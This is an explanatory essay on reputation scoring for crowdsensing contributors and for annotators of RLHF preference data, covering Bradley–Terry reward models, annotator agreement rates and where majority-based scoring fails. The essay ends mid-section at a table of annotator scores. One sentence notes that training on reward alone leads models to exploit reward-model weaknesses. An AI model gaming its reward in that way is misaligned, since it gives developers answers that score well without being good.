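# Reputation scoring for annotators of human preference data, and what crowdsensing can teach it

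## Crowdsensing, preference labelling and reward models

Crowdsensing, or participatory sensing, collects measurements of the physical world from many people's own devices, usually their phones. Researchers use it to map noise, traffic, weather and air pollution. In preference labelling, a paid annotator reads two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and marks the better one. Companies that build chatbots train them on large numbers of these labels. Both methods depend on people whom the organisers mostly do not know and cannot watch at work, and some of the data these people submit is wrong.

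Crowdsensing researchers have worked on this problem since at least the early 2010s. Their usual solution is a reputation score, a number that summarizes a contributor's past record and determines how much the system relies on that person's next contribution. It is not obvious that a method built to clean sensor readings can also clean preference labels. The noise level on a given street at noon has one true value, but two careful people can prefer different answers without either being wrong.

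### From a phone to a noise map

Most crowdsensing projects follow the same steps, which Mousa, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues describe in their survey of the field, *Trust Management and Reputation Systems in Mobile Participatory Sensing Applications*. An administrator announces a task. Participants take measurements, their devices process the readings and send a report, a server combines the reports, and other people look up the result.

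NoiseCapture, a free Android app from French public research institutes, is a working example. It announces its task through an open call, and anybody can install the app without an account. A participant presses start and walks with the phone in hand. Every second, the app computes the sound level from the microphone and attaches the phone's last known GPS position; it stores no audio. Afterwards the participant can add tags (rain, wind, indoors, road traffic, voices) and rate how pleasant the place sounded. If the participant agrees to share the track, the app uploads it to a server, which averages all the readings within each hexagon of ground and shows the averages on a public map. *A Smartphone-Based Crowd-Sourced Database for Environmental Noise Assessment* (Picaut, Boumchich and colleagues, 2021) reports about 74,000 contributors and 60 million one-second readings after three years.

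Some of those contributors are honest people with a faulty device. Boumchich, Picaut and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Calibration of Environmental Acoustics Measurements Using Smartphones*, cite tests in which phone readings differed from a reference meter by nearly 30 decibels, depending on the phone and the app. One phone with an error that large shifts a plain average of ten readings by 3 decibels. NoiseCapture lets users enter a correction, but in the data from 2017 to 2020, 61% of the phones with a correction had one above 15 decibels, which the team considers unrealistic even for poor microphones.

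Other contributors are careless. Participants are usually unpaid volunteers, as Mousa and colleagues point out, and have little reason to mind where the phone is while it measures. A phone in a coat pocket will record a street as quieter than it is. A few people falsify readings deliberately. The survey's examples are hiding a phone in a bag during a noise campaign and putting one in a refrigerator during a weather campaign. A security chip that signs each reading doesn't help against this, because the sensor did record those values.

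A constant fault is the easiest of these to correct. If a phone always reads 6 decibels low, the operator adds 6 to each reading. Boumchich and colleagues estimate such offsets by comparing phones that were in the same hexagon at about the same time, assuming they should all have read the same level. Carelessness and lying are intermittent, so no single correction removes them, and the operator has to judge both the reports and the people who send them.

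Crowdsensing researchers distinguish trust ratings from reputation scores. A trust rating measures how credible one contribution is, while a reputation score describes the contributor and is built from the ratings of their earlier contributions. *Providing Trustworthy Contributions via a Reputation Framework in Social Participatory Sensing Systems* (Amintoosi and Kanhere, 2013) gives the example of a man on a budget who asks his friends to photograph the price labels of vegetarian food. The system rates each photo on its quality and on what the server knows about the friend who took it, and rejects photos rated below a threshold. At regular intervals, it also combines each friend's ratings into a reputation score. The two measures can differ. If someone with an excellent record drops their phone in water, their reputation score should stay high, but the next report from that phone should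 get a low trust rating.

### From a preference pair to a language model

In one preference pair from the dataset that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2022, the prompt is a question about how to study efficiently for a test. One answer is "That's a tough one." The other is a paragraph of advice to break the material into parts, review it daily, avoid distractions and rest. An annotator reads both and picks one. The dataset then holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

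Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such pairs to train a model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the approach that later work followed with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and also ranked answers written by language models. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs.

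The next step is a reward model. Developers take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the model until its rewards predict the annotators' choices. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present as the standard assumption. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

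P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

Training minimises the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

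Finally, the developers train the language model itself. It generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because training on reward alone tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Annotators take no part in this stage, so the reward model applies what it learned from the labelled pairs, including any errors, to answers that no person has compared.

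Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model and treats the change in an answer's probability, relative to the starting model, as the reward. The annotators' labels are the same as those used to train a reward model.

### How a wrong label enters training

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, take their example of an incorrect preference from Anthropic's dataset, where an annotator chose "That's a tough one" as the better answer to a question about studying. They trained ten reward models on the data and, for each pair, averaged the difference between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected answers. The average for this pair was −5.86, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 0.3% chance that an annotator would prefer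 the chosen answer.

An annotator may have clicked on the wrong side, been in a hurry or liked short answers, but the record doesn't include the reason, and standard training weights every label equally. A wrong label has a larger effect than a correct one when the reward model already favours the right response, because a label's effect on the reward gap is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to that label. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the model pulls with a force of 0.27, and one that contradicts it pulls the other way with a force of 0.73. If one label in five were reversed at random, a pair that should settle at a gap of 1 would settle at 0.57.

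For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the reward models on average scored the rejected reply higher. This does not prove that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original annotators on 96% of the group with the largest positive gaps but only 16% of the group with the most negative gaps. If one accepts GPT-4 as the judge, this suggests that the labels with the most negative gaps are mostly wrong. For some pairs with gaps near zero, neither choice would be wrong. In one such pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, both replies to a request for a running routine merely ask what kind of running or programme the person wants.

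### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates go back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), whose annotators chose the best of four answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and InstructGPT, both from OpenAI, used pairs or rankings instead. Anthropic's agreement rate, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is for crowdworkers whom the company had not selected for agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also used crowdworkers.

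Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions, and its annotators worked from a written rubric.

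| Year | Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other, best of four | about 60% |
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired annotators, best of four | 38% to 46% |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with each other | 72% |
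| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who made the training data | 72.6% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who did not | 77.3% |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, "no preference" allowed | 59% |
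| 2026 | Jha | Two experts on the same pair, ties allowed | 49.9% |
| 2026 | *LegalRewardBench* | Double-blind check, with rubric | around 80% |

The rows can't be read as a trend over time because they are not on one scale. Guessing gives 25% agreement with four options, 33% with three and 50% with two. Agreement also depends a good deal on the task. Researchers in the 2020 summarization project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.65% for one overall verdict to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when annotators judged the two separately.

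Annotators may agree on only 60-odd per cent of pairs even when none of their labels are mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a pair has a reward gap of 1, two annotators who answer independently will agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. Annotators can also change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same side 68.0% of the time, though that rests on just 75 comparisons.

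Some of the disagreement is between groups of annotators. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Accidental errors should be rarer in these pairs, yet the crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of them, and on 9.2% the two groups chose opposite winners. These differences cancelled out when Jha ranked six language models by their average results. A reward model does not benefit from averaging in the same way, because it learns from the labels pair by pair. Annotators can also be widely split on open-ended prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements for each comparison and found that annotators often disagreed about which of two good answers was better.

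Papers on other datasets report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Two annotators who agree on 75% of pairs when guessing would give 50% have a kappa of 0.5. Kappa can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured before or after the labels are filtered. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily and reports 0.489 on the raw labels. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose average label was zero. Both increases came from filtering, not from annotators revising their labels. An earlier paper, *Diverging Preferences* (2024),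 examined the ratings in the parent dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of the examples.

### Who does the labelling in 2025 and 2026

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2, is probably the best-documented large case. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five people annotated each pair, and they could search the web but could not use language models. The resulting 40,476 pairs have a kappa of 0.890, again after filtering.

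Smaller projects pick their annotators by hand. A few PhD students labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025), which discarded the 15% of samples on which the students could not agree. Five professional video annotators rated the 64,390 pairs of clips behind *Reward Lightning* (2026). Open crowds are also still in use. Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to companies, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF.

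AI judges now do some of the preference labelling. Developers used GPT-4 to label preference datasets as early as 2023, and *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared the verdicts of four language models on legal answers. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its source documents. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the judges rated 86% of answers fully faithful, and two judges giving that verdict at random at the same rate would agree on at least 74% of answers. The three AI judges that Jha tested matched the crowdworkers more often than the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, and reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of answer pairs when the two answers swapped places.

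Developers have not disclosed how much of their leading models' training still relies on human preference labels. They can check the answer to a maths problem, or a program that has to pass tests, automatically and without preference labels; Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to when there is no right answer. Human labelling is still a substantial business. According to Lambert, a typical contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although all three had access to the strongest AI judges. This is good evidence that the labs find human labels worth paying for, but it does not show how much of their training relies on them.

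## How a sensing system turns past reports into a reputation score

A crowdsensing server gives each new report a trust rating, then uses that rating to update the sender's reputation score.

### Rating the latest report

The server usually has no measurement of its own, so it checks a report against others from the same place and time. Mousa and colleagues call the software that does this a watchdog module. In one of the systems they survey, participants predict when a bus will arrive, and the server rates each prediction by how far it is from the others. Some systems also collect ratings from the people who use the results, or ask other participants to rate the sender. These ratings may also be dishonest, so most systems give less weight to raters with a poor reputation, which reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

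Comparing reports works if most of them are sound and the bad ones are wrong in different ways. If ten people agree to send the same false reading and five honest people send the true one, the honest readings look like the outliers. Mousa and colleagues note that designers commonly assume nobody colludes like this.

Once the server has a score for each participant, it can reject reports from anyone below a threshold, though a participant can still send bad reports by mixing in enough good ones to stay above a fixed threshold. The server can instead accept every report and weight it by the participant's score. Suppose three phones on a street read 70, 71 and 60 decibels, and their owners have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The plain average is 67 decibels and the weighted average is 69.

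### Beta reputation

The simplest widely used score comes from online trading. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted a way to sum up the ratings that buyers and sellers give each other, and researchers working on sensor networks later adopted their formula:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Someone with 8 good reports and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75.

The added 1 and 2 follow from assuming that a contributor sends a good report with some fixed probability p, and that before any reports arrive every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the reports come in, the likelihood of each value of p is proportional to p^good × (1 − p)^bad. This is a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.67 after one good report. With 80 good reports and 20 bad ones the score is 0.79, close to the raw proportion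 of 0.80, because the starting assumption matters less as the record grows.

Jøsang and Ismail let a rating v take any value from −1 (entirely bad) to 1 (entirely good) and give it a weight w. The server adds w(1 + v)/2 to the good total and w(1 − v)/2 to the bad total, so a rating of 0.5 with a weight of 1 adds 0.75 to the good total and 0.25 to the bad. They suggest larger weights for more valuable transactions, so that nobody can build a strong reputation from trivial ones.

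The weak point of the basic Beta model is its fixed p. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe the model as static because it assumes that a contributor's behaviour never changes. But microphones wear out, and volunteers lose interest. The formula also ignores the order of reports, so eight good reports and two bad ones give a score of 0.75 whether the bad ones came first or last.

Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by ageing the record. They choose a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, and the server multiplies both old totals by λ before it adds the new rating:

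new total = λ × old total + latest rating

The server counts all reports equally when λ = 1 and only the latest report when λ = 0. At λ = 0.9, eight good reports followed by two bad ones give a score of 0.66. If the two bad reports come first, the score is 0.79.

Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the effect with a contributor who sends 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. Their formulas give these scores:

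| Forgetting factor λ | After 25 good | After 5 bad | After 25 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ageing) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without ageing, the contributor can send 25 false reports in a row and still have the same score as a newcomer. With ageing at λ = 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 on the seventh false report.

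The table also shows the drawbacks of faster ageing. Because the old totals keep shrinking, the score has a ceiling, however long the contributor behaves well. The ceiling is 0.92 at λ = 0.9 but 0.75 at λ = 0.5, where one bad report takes a contributor with a perfect record down to 0.50. An operator who wants to detect a sudden change has to accept that honest contributors' scores will fluctuate and that the gap between the best and worst contributors will be narrower.

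### Gompertz scoring

A dishonest person can also use a good reputation to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making some honest sales and by praising each other, and the buyer became suspicious only just before paying. A crowdsensing participant could likewise send accurate readings for months and then send false ones. Under Beta reputation without ageing, the first false report after 25 good ones lowers the score only from 0.96 to 0.93.

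For this reason, Amintoosi and Kanhere consider Beta reputation too mild. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2014) make the same criticism in *Improving Data Quality with an Accumulated Reputation Model in Participatory Sensing Systems*, and add that a participant may send corrupted data for only a short time. A penalty that builds up slowly may therefore come too late to prevent the harm.

Huang, Kanhere and Hu chose a different curve for their noise-monitoring system, the Gompertz function, which Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality:

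score = a · exp(b · exp(c · x))

Here x sums up the contributor's ratings and a is the highest possible score. The constants b and c are both negative; b shifts the curve sideways and c sets how steep it is. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = −3, the calculation runs as follows:

| x | exp(−3x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20.1 | 0.000000002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A contributor in the middle of the range scores 0.37, lower than the 0.5 that Beta reputation gives a newcomer, and one at the bottom scores almost 0.

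The idea was to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Mousa and colleagues compare the slow gain to the way people come to trust one another, through a long run of good behaviour. The quick loss limits the harm a trusted participant can do after turning dishonest, and may discourage people from trying. With the constants from one of their examples, b = −10 and c = −1.5, the score rises from almost 0 at x = 0 to only 0.11 after one unit of good conduct (x = 1), then to 0.61 at x = 2 and 0.89 at x = 3.

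The curve alone can't make trust quicker to lose than to gain, though. A contributor whose x falls from 3 to 2 loses what they gained when it rose from 2 to 3. The difference has to come from how the server calculates x. Mousa and colleagues describe a version in which x is an aged sum of past ratings, with a higher ageing factor for participants who have misbehaved, so that bad conduct fades more slowly. Suppose good ratings fade by a factor of 0.7 with each new report and bad ones by 0.8. After ten more reports, a good rating keeps 3% of its original weight and a bad one keeps 11%, so the participant needs several good reports to make up for each bad one.

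In the noise-monitoring system, the server groups reports by location, and the watchdog module rates each report from 0 to 1. The rating immediately sets how much the report counts in the noise estimate, and it also goes into the Gompertz calculation of the phone's reputation. According to Mousa and colleagues, the experiments showed that reputation scores adapted quickly when participants changed their behaviour. Amintoosi and Kanhere add that the system did better than Beta reputation and better than combining the readings without reputation scores.

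It is less clear that the Gompertz curve itself helps. Mousa and colleagues prefer Gompertz scoring because it can combine ageing with separate rewards and penalties, but Beta reputation can do the same. Jøsang and Ismail's formula already includes ageing, and their weights could serve as penalties. If each bad report counts five times, 8 good reports and 2 bad ones score 9/20, or 0.45, instead of the standard formula's 0.75. Unless both systems use the same ageing and penalties, a better result for Gompertz scoring is mostly evidence that penalties help.

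### The accumulated reputation model

In their accumulated reputation model (ARM), Yu and colleagues instead use the Gompertz curve to score each report, and a contributor's reputation is an average of those scores. For example, suppose five phones report fine-particle pollution levels of 48, 49, 51, 52 and 90 micrograms per cubic metre.

The server begins by looking for outliers. It gives the five readings equal weight, which produces an average A of 58. It then calculates a new weight m for each reading s:

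m is proportional to 1 / ((s − A)² / D + ε)

D is the sum of all five squared distances from the average, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Readings far from the average get low weights. The server uses these weights to calculate a new average, recalculates the weights from that average, and repeats both steps until they stop changing. With ε = 0.1, the average moves from 58 to 51.8 after one pass and settles at 50.9. By then the reading of 90 has a weight of about 2%, and the other four have about 24% or 25% each.

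The server then rescales the weights so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, and puts each one into the Gompertz curve. Yu and colleagues set a = 1 and b = −1. If c is −3, the four similar readings score between 0.93 and 0.95, and the reading of 90 scores almost 0.

Because of this rescaling, at least one phone scores near zero in every round, however good the data are, unless all the weights are equal. Without the phone that reported 90, for example, the other four readings average exactly 50. The readings of 48 and 52 are now the furthest from the average, so they have the lowest weights, and the rescaling turns both weights into −1. The two phones that gave these readings scored at least 0.93 when the bad phone was included, but they score practically 0 without it, although their readings haven't changed and are only 2 micrograms from the average.

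The last step protects people from such bad luck. The server computes a participant's reputation as a trimmed mean of all their past scores, dropping a fixed share from the top and the same share from the bottom and averaging the rest. Someone with nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0 has a plain average of 0.86, but dropping one score from each end raises it to 0.95. The server then estimates pollution by averaging the current readings, weighted by these reputations.

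Trimming also protects occasional liars. If the server drops a tenth of the scores from each end, a participant who lies in fewer than a tenth of the rounds loses almost no reputation. The trimmed mean also gives old and recent scores equal weight. In the earlier example of a contributor who turns dishonest after 25 good reports, five bad rounds lower the reputation only from 0.95 to 0.87, while Beta reputation without ageing would fall from 0.96 to 0.81. In this example, ARM is more forgiving than the Beta formula, which Yu and colleagues criticise as too mild.

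### When half the participants are bad

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from calculations and simulations rather than real participants. Huang, Kanhere and Hu implemented their system for noise monitoring, but Jøsang and Ismail's examples are calculations from their own formulas, and both Yu and colleagues and Amintoosi and Kanhere tested their designs in simulation. In a simulation of pollution monitoring, the researchers choose the true pollution level, generate reports around it and check how close the system's estimate is. They also choose how the simulated participants misbehave, and real participants may misbehave in ways the researchers didn't think of.

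Yu and colleagues simulated 40 participants who each sent a pollution reading in each of 50 rounds. Normal participants sent accurate data at least 90% of the time. Inexperienced participants, who might have left the phone in a bag, did so 50% to 60% of the time, and malicious ones 10% to 20% of the time. The simulation used four mixes of these groups. The last column below shows the estimated bad reports per round, based on the midpoints of those ranges.

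| Mix | Normal | Inexperienced | Malicious | Bad reports per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 3 | 2 | about 5 of 40 |
| B | 30 | 7 | 3 | about 7 of 40 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 5 | about 12 of 40 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 20, colluding | about 18 of 40 |

They compared ARM with the noise-monitoring system of Huang, Kanhere and Hu and with a method based on self-organizing maps, a kind of neural network that groups similar records. In mix A all three stayed close to the true level, except in rounds 12 and 39, when the noise-monitoring system was far off. In mix B all three were slightly less accurate, and ARM was a little closer to the true level than the others.

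In mixes C and D, half the participants are bad. In mix C, ARM still gave accurate results, the self-organizing maps did somewhat worse, and the noise-monitoring system was very inaccurate. In mix D, the estimates from all three fluctuated strongly, but ARM was the most reliable and the noise-monitoring system was again the least.

Mix C was easier than "half the participants" suggests. Inexperienced participants were right more often than not, so about 28 of the 40 readings in a typical round were accurate, which gave outlier detection a clear majority to work with. Mix D was much harder, with about 22 accurate readings against 18 bad ones from colluders. If the colluders lied in every round, as Yu and colleagues suggest at one point, the bad readings would slightly outnumber the good.

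The outlier step often failed in these two mixes because it can only pick out whoever is in the minority, so normal participants repeatedly received low scores for accurate readings. Their reputations were less affected. In mix D, a normal participant's reputation stayed fairly high and rose gradually over the 50 rounds, while a malicious participant's fell.

Averaging over many rounds explains this. If honest readings are a slight majority in most rounds, the outlier step is right more often than wrong, and the difference adds up over 50 rounds. ARM starts every round with equal weights and, unlike methods that estimate the true value and each contributor's reliability together, doesn't use reputations to decide which readings are outliers. It must therefore fail if colluders outnumber honest participants in every round, because the honest ones look like outliers every time and averaging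 can't correct the error. Yu and colleagues accept that a large enough group of colluders can make the result "ridiculous". They did not simulate a mix with more than half bad participants.

There are also reasons to be cautious about ARM's lead over its rivals. Yu and colleagues present their results as graphs with verbal comparisons and give no error figures, so the size of the lead is unclear. They also say the noise-monitoring system judges participants only on their current data. But Amintoosi and Kanhere, citing the same work, say it builds a long-term reputation score, and Mousa and colleagues say it uses a device's history. If the simulated version ignored past data, ARM was compared with a weakened version of that system.

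### Adding the contributor's standing

All of the scores so far depend only on the reports a person has sent. Amintoosi and Kanhere's framework, in which people collect data for their friends on a social network, also considers who the person is. It bases each participant's standing on five things: relevant expertise, promptness, familiarity with the area, length of friendship with the requester, and time since the two last interacted. A Gompertz curve converts friendship length into a score. With the constants in their simulation, a friendship of one year scores 0.16 and one of four years 0.91.

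To arrive at a trust rating, the system sorts this standing and the quality of the contribution into four levels each and looks up the result in a table of 16 rules:

| Quality of contribution | Low standing | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Lower-middle | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Upper-middle | Medium | High | High | High |
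| High | High | High | Very high | Very high |

Quality matters more than standing, so a poor photo from a close and knowledgeable friend gets a medium rating, while an excellent photo from somebody of low standing gets a high one. The system uses fuzzy logic, which allows a contribution to be partly in one level and partly in the next. Several rules then apply at once, and the system blends their results into one number between 0 and 1.

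A trust rating above 0.7 raises the requester's trust in the participant, a rating below 0.3 lowers it, and a rating in between leaves it unchanged. The system then calculates reputation scores from these trust values using an adapted version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links that point to them. A participant's reputation depends on how much other members trust them, and trust from members with a high reputation counts for more.

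Amintoosi and Kanhere's update formula gives the least trustworthy contributions the smallest penalties, although they describe their framework as punishing such contributions severely. When the requester gives no rating, the reward or penalty equals the contribution's trust rating multiplied by (1 − the requester's reputation). If the requester's reputation is 0.5, a contribution with a trust rating of 0.9 brings a reward of 0.45, while one rated 0.1 brings a penalty of only 0.05 and one rated 0 brings no penalty.

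In their simulation of 100 members and 5,000 data-collection campaigns, the system raised "overall trust" by more than 15% compared with other methods. Overall trust is the average rating the system gives to the contributions it accepts, so a table of rules that gave higher ratings would raise it without making any photo more accurate. The simulation also set the quality of each contribution to within 0.1 of the sender's standing, so it assumes that people of good standing send good data and can't test whether they do.

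A second simulation better shows how the scores respond to change. Ten of the 60 members with high standing became slow and careless between campaigns 1,000 and 4,000, then returned to normal. By campaign 4,000, their reputations were well below those of the other 50. Amintoosi and Kanhere tracked one member's score throughout, and it recovered considerably after the lapse ended.

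## What counts as the right answer in each setting

All the scoring methods described so far treat a gap between one person's report and a better estimate as evidence that the person is unreliable. That inference depends on four premises:

1. Each task has one true value.
2. Honest errors scatter around that value, some too high and some too low.
3. Some check exists that does not depend on the contributors.
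4. People who were reliable on past tasks will be reliable on the next one.

If a task has one true value, two different reports can't both be right. If honest errors scatter around that value, the average of many reports is close to it, so a report far from the average is probably wrong. An independent check catches cases where the average is wrong. And if a contributor's reliability stays stable over time, past mistakes are a reason to discount their next report.

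### How well sensing fits

An air-quality reading fits all four premises fairly well. The air at a bus stop at noon contains a certain mass of fine particles per cubic metre, whether or not anybody measures it. Cheap sensors err in both directions. The city may run an official monitoring station nearby, whose readings don't depend on the volunteers. A worn-out sensor also stays worn out from one day to the next.

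A crowdsensing server may combine readings from a whole block, even though pollution can change sharply within a few metres. Suppose nine phones at a busy kerb report 50 micrograms per cubic metre and one in a courtyard behind the houses reports 20. The server will treat the courtyard phone as faulty, although every phone correctly measured the air around it.

Phones in bags cause a different problem in a noise survey, because their errors are all in the same direction. If seven of ten participants keep their phones in their bags on a cold day, the average is too low and the three careful participants look like outliers. Past records can't be used to detect this if everyone held their phone properly in summer.

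In both cases, though, someone could have found the right answer by taking a good instrument to the location. There may be no comparable way to resolve a disagreement between annotators.

Reward models also assume a kind of single true value. In the Bradley–Terry model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, each answer to a prompt has a single latent reward. Annotators can still disagree, but only by chance, as if each were tossing the same weighted coin. If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, every annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A.

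Now suppose instead that 73% of people always prefer A and 27% always prefer B. With one label per person, the data look the same as under the coin-toss model, since 73% of the labels favour A and two annotators picked at random agree just as often. But a vote for B is now an accurate report of the annotator's preference rather than noise. Asking the same people again would help to tell the two cases apart, although people also change their minds, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found.

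### Four preference tasks

Preference labelling covers very different kinds of judgement. The table applies the premises to four tasks, with the air-quality reading for comparison.

| Task | One true value? | Do honest errors scatter? | Independent check? | Does reliability carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-quality reading | Yes, at one spot | Mostly | Official station | Mostly |
| Code with a hidden bug | Yes, for correctness | No, people miss the same bug | Run the code | Yes, for similar code |
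| Two summaries of one article | For accuracy only | Partly | The article, for accuracy | For accuracy only |
| A joke | No | No error to scatter | None | Only taste carries over |
| Contested political question | Not between partisan answers | No, ratings form two camps | None that both sides accept | Only the person's side carries over |

In the code example, an annotator compares two programs, and the neater one crashes when its input is an empty list. If the user needs working code, the other program is better, and anyone can confirm this by running both. But honest annotators who miss the bug will all choose the neater program. If 70% of annotators do so, the majority is wrong, and adding more annotators only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A system that scored people by their distance from the majority would penalise the 30% who found the bug.

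A reader can check two summaries against the article for misstatements, but the article doesn't determine how long a summary should be. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of answer pairs on which annotators had disagreed and recorded the causes, often several for one pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For one prompt, which asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator's choice between two summaries can reflect both a judgement of accuracy and a preference for brevity, and the label doesn't show which decided it. A good record of spotting misstatements doesn't indicate how long the next reader will want a summary to be.

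When annotators choose the funnier of two jokes, no fact can show that either choice is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* has a similar case, in which two models wrote different verses in response to a request for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The share of a given population that would prefer joke A does have a true value. But when annotators are used to estimate that share, they are poll respondents, and dropping those who disagree with the majority would bias the estimate.

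Political questions are the most mixed of the four. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recruited 7,434 Americans and covered 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, read one AI answer on each and rated how much they approved of it. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
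|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default answer from the Grok model | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Participants rated single answers, so we can only guess how they would choose between two. The camps would mostly choose opposite winners if shown the two partisan answers, and neither would be wrong. Both would lean towards the balanced answer over Grok's default. This suggests that even on a divisive topic, most people would agree on the better answer in some pairs.

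The wording of the question matters too. In *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the Polarization Research Lab asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the models leaned towards Democratic views. Asking which answer leans further left is therefore closer to taking a measurement than asking which answer is better.

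Judging code and checking a summary against its article both resemble measurement, except that annotators make the same mistakes. Choosing between two jokes or two partisan answers is closer to voting.

### A careful annotator who scores below a coin-flipper

Most preference datasets mix these kinds of task, so a single reputation score averages over all of them. Suppose a dataset has 100 factual items and 100 that depend on values, and the system scores annotators by how often they match the majority.

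| Annotator | Matches on 100 factual items | Matches on 100 value-laden items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority values | 95 | 100 | 97.5% |
| Careful, minority values | 95 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% |

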